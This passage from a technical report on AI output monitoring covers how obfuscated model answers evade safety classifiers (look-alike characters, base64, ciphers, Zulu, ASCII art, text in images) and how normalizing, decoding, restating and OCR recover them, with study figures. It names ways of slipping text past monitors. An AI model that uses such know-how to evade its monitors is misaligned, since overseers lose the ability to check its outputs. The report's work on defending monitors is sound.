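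A monitor could lose more than that average suggests. Because the fidelity score weights words by frequency, it falls only slightly when a rare word shares a code with a common one. The classifier then learns to treat both words mostly like the common one. If the rare word is the name of a dangerous substance, the monitor may miss it even when it is spelled normally. A developer could reserve separate codes for such names, though this would reduce stability somewhat.

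The conflict is milder when the defender guards against fewer alterations. When the attacker could only reorder the inner letters of words, a version of the method that prioritized stability kept 81.4% accuracy under every possible reordering. This result fits Sperduti and Moreo's finding that few words differ only in the order of their inner letters.

### Gains on altered text

Bitton and colleagues tested their normalizer with five hate-speech classifiers already trained on difficult examples. The table gives the classifiers' average score out of 100.

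| Alteration | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Similar-looking Unicode characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Added punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Added spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Look-alike digits and keyboard symbols | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The normalizer almost completely undid alterations that have a single correct reversal. It helped much less with added spaces and punctuation, because some of those marks could have belonged in the original text. It had no effective rule for look-alike digits or typing errors, so those scores were almost unchanged. Normalizing ordinary text hardly changed the average score, but the test was in English and provides little evidence about other scripts.

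People who adapted to the normalizer evaded it more easily. Cybersecurity specialists wrote 98 altered examples, many with typing errors and look-alike digits or symbols. In the second half of the session, they could read the normalizer's code. Normalization raised the average score on these examples only from 39.5 to 41.3.

Bhalerao and colleagues tested classifiers for Facebook posts that beg for likes or comments. They altered each word of more than two letters in one of ten ways, chosen at random. Their two repair rules, one for separated letters and one for look-alikes, covered five of the ten. The table shows each classifier's AUROC, where guessing would give 0.5. FastText builds a vector for each word from short sequences of its letters.

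| Classifier | Normal text, no repair | Normal text, repair | Altered text, no repair | Altered text, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| FastText, trained on 10,000 normal posts | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| FastText, trained on 5,000 normal and 5,000 altered posts | 0.786 | 0.787 | 0.649 | 0.750 |

For FastText trained on normal posts, repair recovered about three quarters of the loss. Adding altered posts to its training data helped far less, and gave no further benefit once the repair rules were in place. For BERT, repair recovered only a little over a third of the loss. The researchers also designed word vectors that change little when the spelling changes. With repair, the score of a classifier using these vectors fell only from 0.704 to 0.673, but FastText with repair still performed better on altered text.

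These classifiers are older and labeled posts written by people, but spelling repair also helped the Polish classifier that Górski and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Damage to other languages, code and mathematics

Rules that repair altered English can damage harmless text of other kinds. Some normalizers also strip accents, since people sometimes add them to disguise words. The table shows how rules without exceptions could damage harmless text.

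| Rule | Original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | 2⁵ = 32 | 25 = 32 |
| NFKC | 1¼ cups of flour | 11⁄4 cups of flour |
| Removing accents | "año", Spanish for "year" | "ano", Spanish for "anus" |
| Mapping Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin | "сор", Russian for "litter" | "cop" |
| Replacing "()" with "o" | print() | printo |
| Replacing "2" with "z" | H2O | HzO |
| Correcting spelling | elif, a command in the Python language | elf |

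Bhalerao and colleagues map 38 symbol combinations to letters, including "()". That replacement makes sense in a social media post, but empty brackets are common in computer code. The Unicode Consortium says NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", partly because letter style can carry meaning in mathematics.

Character replacement can also corrupt whole passages in other alphabets. "Библиотека закрывается в девять" is Russian for "The library closes at nine". A table that replaced only the Cyrillic letters а, е, о, р, с, у and х would change 9 of its 28 letters to Latin ones. A monitor trained on normal Russian would receive text much like the output of an attack. In Greek, the same kind of table would change the ν and ρ in "νερό" ("water") to "v" and "p".

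A normalizer can avoid much of this by identifying the language of each passage before it maps any letters, and by leaving code, formulas and known names alone. But people can hide altered text in the exempt passages. For example, a user could ask the model to put an ordinary answer inside a code block so the repair rules skip it.

### Classifying the original and the repaired text

A monitor can reduce the risk from bad repairs by scoring both the original and the repaired text and using the higher score. If an altered harmful answer scores 0.40 as written and 0.95 after repair, the monitor acts on 0.95. If a bad repair lowers the score of a harmful answer, the original can still trigger the monitor. If the monitor required both versions to exceed the threshold, an altered harmful answer could pass because its original version scored low.

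Using the higher of the two scores can't reduce false positives if the threshold stays the same, because a harmless text now passes only if both the original and repaired versions pass. If the false-positive rate is *a* for the original texts and *b* for the repaired ones, the combined rate lies between the larger of the two and *a* + *b*. If both rates are 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. Any increase comes only from texts that the normalizer changes, since the many texts it leaves unchanged receive the same score twice.

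In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 1% on 999,000 harmless responses produces 9,990 false alarms. Suppose the normalizer changes 10% of those responses, and the monitor flags 2% of the changed responses only in their repaired form. That adds 1,998 false alarms and raises the overall rate to 1.2%. The operator could return to 1% by raising the threshold for both versions, but the monitor would then miss more harmful answers in plain text. Raising the threshold only for the repaired version would avoid that loss. The operator could also send responses flagged in their repaired form to a more accurate second classifier, as in Anthropic's two-stage systems, instead of blocking them immediately.

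The monitor can save computation by scoring the repaired version only when it differs from the original. If a word could be repaired in more than one way, the monitor may need to score more than two versions, such as one with "fail" and one with "fall", but each additional version increases the chance of a false alarm.

The additional false alarms also fall on the users whose responses the normalizer changes. In the example, the false positive rate stays at 1% for unchanged responses. If the changed responses also started at 1%, their rate triples to 3%. The changed responses could include much of the provider's traffic in Russian, computer code or mathematics, so an operator needs to measure false positives separately for each of these groups before switching the normalizer on.

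## Decoding, restating and rendering outputs before classification

Character repair helps when altered text still contains recognizable words, but it cannot decode base64, translate Zulu, or read large letters built from rows of symbols. For these, a provider can convert a copy of the whole answer before classification. A program can decode the copy, a language model can restate it in plain English, or software can render it as an image and read the text in the image.

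### Decoding in several passes

A decoder looks for signs of a known encoding or a foreign language, converts the text and passes the result to the monitor. Because the converted text may itself need converting, the decoder repeats the process until it finds nothing more to convert or reaches a set limit.

| Pass | Text | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TGEgYmlibGlvdGVjYSBjaWVycmEgYSBsYXMgbnVldmU= | Recognizes base64 and decodes it |
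| 2 | La biblioteca cierra a las nueve | Recognizes Spanish and translates it |
| 3 | The library closes at nine | Finds nothing to convert and stops |

Without a limit on decoding, a text with hundreds of layers of encoding could take a long time to decode. The operator also has to decide what to do with text that still looks encoded when the decoder reaches the limit.

Recognizing an encoding can be harder than reversing it. The word "book" is valid base64 because it has four characters, all in the base64 alphabet, but it decodes to "n", an invalid byte and a dollar sign. A decoder should therefore keep a result only if it is readable. Short texts can pass that check by accident. Moving each letter of "cheer" seven places along the alphabet gives "jolly", so a decoder that tries every shift cannot tell which word the writer meant. This ambiguity is rare in longer passages.

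### What decoding added in DecipherGuard

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with the toll-road operator Transurban to build a decoder for company chatbots. The program first tries to decode the prompt as base64. If that fails, a language detector checks for Zulu, and a translation service converts any Zulu into English. If the text isn't Zulu, the program shifts the alphabet by each possible number of places until the detector identifies the result as English. Llama Guard 3 then classifies the text. The program makes only one kind of conversion per prompt, so it would stop after the first pass in the table above.

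The researchers also trained Llama Guard further on jailbreak prompts. To test the system, they disguised 1,879 harmful requests in ten ways, three of which were encodings or translations. The complete system blocked 94.05% of the jailbreak prompts set aside for testing, 36 to 65 percentage points more than the three existing safeguards they compared it with. It improved most on the three alterations the decoder can reverse.

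| Alteration | Blocked by Llama Guard alone | Blocked by DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Shifted alphabet | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

The extra training contributed more to the high overall score than the decoder did. Llama Guard blocked 57.65% of all the jailbreak prompts by itself, 76.23% with the decoder, 92.31% with the extra training and 94.05% with both. The extra training examples included the same ten disguises, and all were labeled "unsafe", so the guard may have learned to treat an encoding as a sign of attack. The test could not show whether this happened because all 2,000 safe prompts were in plain English. On those prompts, the false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to 1.12%.

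The version with the decoder and no extra training provides better evidence for decoding. It gained 18.6 points overall, which means an average gain of about 62 points on the three disguises the decoder can reverse if it had no effect on the other seven.

Yang and colleagues tested the decoder only on prompts, so its value for output monitoring is an inference, though a reasonable one, since the same software can decode an answer. However, an answer may contain a short encoded passage within ordinary prose, and the decoder would have to find where it starts and ends. Models also make encoding mistakes. If a model leaves one character out of a base64 passage, a simple decoder may turn everything after the gap into nonsense. A determined user could repair the gap, so the monitor's decoder should try to repair it too.

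Decoding is most useful when a guard model cannot read the altered text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, separated this failure from cases in which a guard recovers the meaning but still answers "safe". They trained a probe to recognize harmful content in the activations of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on plain prompts, then applied it to altered ones. Of 100 harmful prompts with invisible characters inserted, one guard passed 8 in which the probe found harmful content, and the other passed 7. More training on verdicts could correct these errors, but it cannot correct those in which the guard never recovers the content.

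On ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts. The probe had no reliable signal on ciphers, so the researchers could not determine which failure was responsible. A decoder would help in either case by giving the guard plain text.

A language model can also decode outputs, but it may be able to read fewer codes than its operator expects. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, a 2025 paper, reports that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could decipher only text encoded with methods common in their training data. Newer models can probably decipher more. For published encodings, an ordinary program is still faster and makes no copying errors, so a provider needs a model mainly for languages and informal codes.

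### Decoding with a key from the conversation

No standard decoder can interpret a coded answer such as "The bakery sleeps at nine", because the key is in an earlier message. Sharma and colleagues had to handle such answers when they graded attacks on their constitutional classifiers, so they first used two language-model steps to turn disguised answers into plain English.

The first model read the user's prompt and wrote instructions for decoding the answer, including a list of any substituted words or letters. For the bakery sentence, the list would be "bakery = library, sleeps = closes". The second model received only these instructions and the answer. It had to decode the whole message without adding, omitting, correcting or summarizing anything, and keep technical terms as they were. It also had to leave an answer unchanged if it was already in clear English. This rule matters because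 a model may ignore a request to answer in code and refuse in plain words, and decoding that refusal would garble it.

The researchers used this method to grade answers rather than block them. It could also work in an output monitor with access to the conversation, though it would add two model calls and the first model could misinterpret the code. The first model needs only the prompt, so it can prepare the instructions before the answer arrives. Its output also indicates whether the answer is likely to need decoding, so a provider could skip the second step for most conversations.

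### What restating loses

A more general method is to have a language model paraphrase, translate or summarize every answer and give the monitor the new version. The operator doesn't have to list the possible encodings, because the model can work out many kinds of altered text by itself. But the monitor then depends on what the model keeps.

A gardening answer with instructions to dissolve 20 grams of fertilizer in ten litres of water and wait two days might be summarized as an explanation of how to feed plants. That summary identifies the topic but doesn't show how detailed the instructions were. Written rules for dangerous subjects often permit general education but restrict exact procedures, so losing the quantities can change the correct verdict. A paraphrase keeps more than a summary, but it may still replace a rare technical term with a common one.

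In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on prompts. They put harmful and harmless requests into images in six ways, then had a vision-language model convert the images to text for WildGuard, a text-only model. The harmless requests came from a set that models often refuse by mistake.

| What WildGuard received | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Content words kept from harmful requests |
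|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text outside the image | 9% | 0% | |
| An exact transcript | 92% | 69% | 79.6% |
| A paraphrase of the transcript | 42% | 46% | 25.0% |
| A restatement as a plain request | About 69% | About 48% | 39.6% |

The improvement in detection came from transcribing the images, and both kinds of rewriting then reversed part of it. Rewriting also reduced false alarms, so part of the drop in detection was a general shift towards "safe" verdicts. The four other guards tested also caught fewer harmful requests after rewriting than with the exact transcript.

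Restating computer code as prose caused a larger drop in detection. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests written as code, but only 21% after a model restated them as ordinary requests. An output monitor could similarly miss a harmful program if it read only a one-sentence description, which leaves out the code that makes the program usable.

The monitor can avoid relying only on the restatement by also checking the earlier version, as with normalized text. In a larger test, the researchers used eleven disguises and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. The guard's main input in this test was the restated request, and the last row adds the original text or image transcript.

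| Protection | Requests for which some disguise worked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard on the restated request | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard on both versions | 43% | 83.3% |

Checking both versions provided most of the added safety, but the system then refused more than four fifths of these difficult harmless requests, which would be far less common in ordinary traffic. None of the 30 configurations in the main test reduced successful attacks to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. These results show why a provider needs to measure false alarms separately for each version of the text. The experiments used small open models and checked only inputs, so they don't show how an output monitor would perform.

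### Translation and refusals

Translation is a form of restating that developers have tested on many languages. *Translate, then Detect*, a 2025 study by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared classifying people's posts directly with translating them into English first. Translating first gave better results in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had not been trained on the same kind of data, but in only 3 of 7 languages when it had.

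The benefit was greater for languages with more text on the web and better translation systems. A provider that translates everything could therefore improve its monitoring of Spanish far more than its monitoring of Amharic. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also warns that translation can introduce or hide toxic content, and that dialects and text that mixes languages are particularly difficult.

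A safety-trained model may also refuse to translate the text that the monitor most needs to check. If the software treats "I can't help with that" as the translation, the classifier will receive a harmless English sentence and may pass a harmful answer. The software needs to detect such refusals and send the original text to another monitor. In *Translate, then Detect*, further training on translation reduced refusals by Llama 3.1 in every language. The retrained model translated all the manually checked texts that the original model had apparently refused. However, the extra training sometimes made toxicity detection worse in languages with little available text.

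A model that restates text can also make subtler errors. Without the earlier conversation, it might "correct" the bakery sentence to "The bakery closes at nine", which reads better but removes a clue that something was odd. Like an LLM judge, it might also follow instructions inside the text. Asking for an exact conversion, as Sharma and colleagues did, allows fewer such changes than asking for a summary.

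### Reading text as an image

Rendering starts from what appears on the screen, whereas the previous methods start from character codes. Software draws the answer as an image, and optical character recognition (OCR) converts that image into a new text version for the monitor. A vision-language model can also assess the image directly.

Rendering the output as an image removes invisible characters and makes many confusables harmless, as with pixel models. It can also show letters in ASCII art that a monitor cannot recognize from the characters alone. But the image has to match the user's screen, because ASCII art lines up only if every character has the same width, and a different font can make it unreadable.

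Image size also matters. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) examines the scale above which vision-language models can no longer reliably recognize words in ASCII art. Shrinking the image can make the overall shape clearer, because the individual characters may dominate at a large scale. A monitor could check the text at several sizes, but this would require more computing and create more chances for false alarms.

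OCR also makes mistakes on ordinary text. It may read "modern" as "modem" because "rn" resembles "m". The monitor should therefore check the original characters as well as the OCR output, as it should when it normalizes text.

In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), Wang, Huang and colleagues, who also developed MTTM, tested image moderation. They collected 5,000 images from four social media platforms and found 240 that were toxic and deliberately altered. They sorted the alterations into 21 kinds. The most common was scribbling over the text, which appeared in 46.3% of the 240 images. Others included blurring, rotation and unusual layouts.

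The researchers then tested moderation products from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The products detected an average of 97.8% of 150 harmful images from the internet, but missed between 0% and 100% of the researchers' altered images, depending on the product, the type of content and the alteration. A system that combined OCR with a text classifier missed 44% to 100% of abusive texts.

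Retraining a similar system on 1,000 images it had missed reduced its miss rates to between 4% and 36%, with no loss of accuracy on the original test set. As in the MTTM retraining, the added examples were all toxic, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on altered images. These products are old, but their failures show why a monitor needs tests of both reading and classification, because even a perfect classifier can't detect words that the OCR program has lost.

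### Text inside generated images

A model that generates images can write an answer into a picture. A monitor that checks only the accompanying text would miss it, even if every word in the image is spelled normally.

Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, asked five image models to draw offensive words and checked the results with OCR and a text classifier. The classifier recognized all the words when given them as ordinary text. When the words were in images, OCR and the classifier together caught between 49.66% and 90.83%, depending on the image model. The better of two filters designed for offensive scenes caught at most 46.45%.

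Some of the missed words had small spelling errors or drawing flaws but were still easy for people to recognize. The detection rate was highest for the model that drew text best. The other models' lower rates may partly reflect images in which even a person could not read the word, so not every miss necessarily exposed a reader to harmful text. Correcting spelling after OCR could recover some of the legible words.

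The rest of the picture can also change what the words mean, and extracting the text removes that context. Kumar and colleagues note that the name of a disease may be neutral on a hospital sign but offensive beside a particular group of people. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) makes a similar point about hate speech that depends on a combination of words, symbols and scene. It includes harmful images from current image generators that passed every moderation system in the test, and suggests that misspelled or distorted words may have contributed.

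A monitor that processes the whole image can use both the text and its surroundings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a reasoning model that checks each finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts written to produce forbidden images and had another model grade the results.

| Mode | Forbidden images generated | Caught by the image check | Caught by the prompt check | Caught by either |
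|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 87.3% | 77.2% | 96.1% |
| Thinking | 464 | 76.9% | 47.8% | 87.5% |

In thinking mode, the model often turned a forbidden request into a safe image, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The lower detection rates in thinking mode therefore do not mean that more forbidden images reached users. The figures cover many kinds of forbidden image and do not show how well the monitor reads text.

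OpenAI also considered technical information inside images. A bioweapons expert found that a few of the model's pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task. The company therefore applied a version of its biological safety policy to every image. According to OpenAI, the monitor performed about as well as its text monitors on a test set of 772 images in this category.

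For the next version, OpenAI adapted biology and cybersecurity tests that it normally gives to language models. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the model had to draw its working and final answer in an image, and graders marked only the final answer. Neither version of the model reached OpenAI's "high" capability threshold in either subject. Developers could use the same method with harmless science questions to measure how much useful information a model can put into a picture, then check whether the monitor can read it.

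### Delay and computing cost

An image generator normally finishes a picture before showing it, so a monitor has time to check the whole result. Converting output before classification is harder when text is streamed.

Some conversions need only a short delay. Base64 works in groups of four characters, so a program can decode "VGhl" as "The" without waiting for the next group. Translation needs more text. The German sentence "Die Bibliothek macht um neun Uhr zu" means "The library closes at nine", but with "auf" as the last word it would mean "The library opens at nine". A summary needs the complete answer, or at least a complete section.

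A provider could show ordinary text immediately and hold back only passages that appear to need conversion. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens delays them by two seconds, plus the time needed for conversion and classification. The user would notice a pause, but most answers would be unaffected. The provider could instead check the converted text after delivery. This could identify an account for investigation, but it would be too late to stop that answer.

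Restating every answer also takes a lot of compute. A paraphrase contains roughly as many tokens as the original, so using the same model could nearly double the compute needed to write answers. If a lightweight detector selected only 2% of answers of typical length for restating, the extra compute would be about 2%, plus whatever the detector uses. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the full system took 1.9 times as long as the guard alone and made 2.2 times as many calls to the main model.

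However, as in Anthropic's two-stage systems, the first stage has to catch the altered text. To catch agreed substitute words, it needs a signal from the conversation, such as a message that assigns new meanings to words.

### Withholding text that the monitor cannot decode

Even a good decoder will sometimes fail. When it does, a provider could withhold the text instead of assuming it is safe. This would protect against unfamiliar encodings without requiring the provider to know how each one works, but only if the text looks unreadable to the monitor, so a fluent sentence with a secret meaning would still pass.

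A strict rule against unreadable text can block text that people have legitimate reasons to receive. Web pages can contain images in base64, programmers use long random identifiers, and encrypted files are supposed to be unreadable without a key. A language detector may also fail on a rare language. DecipherGuard's detector supports 75 languages, while people speak thousands, so a strict rule could deny speakers of an unsupported language almost every answer.

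Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, and another 1% of harmless answers contain a long passage that it cannot decode. Withholding those answers too would double the rate to 2%. In the earlier example with 999,000 harmless responses, the monitor would withhold another 9,990, probably mostly from programmers and speakers of less common languages.

A rule that flags unusual-looking text can perform badly even on ordinary English. Yang and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The threshold was meant to keep false positives within 1%, but the filter flagged 26.75% of the 2,000 safe prompts and caught only 28.67% of the jailbreak prompts.

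A provider can make withholding unreadable output less disruptive by limiting it to long passages in conversations where another monitor has already found signs of a dangerous subject. A short identifier has little room for instructions, and an unreadable file is less worrying in a conversation about web design than after questions about restricted chemicals. The system could also send uncertain cases to a stronger monitor, or ask the model for a plain version, which it would have to confirm matches the original.

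When a user legitimately needs an encoded file, the provider could avoid having to decode it. The model would write the content in plain text, the monitor would check it, and ordinary software would then encode it. This would work for a web page or a text attachment, but not for an answer in a language the monitor can't read. For that, the provider needs a monitor trained on the language or help from people who speak it.
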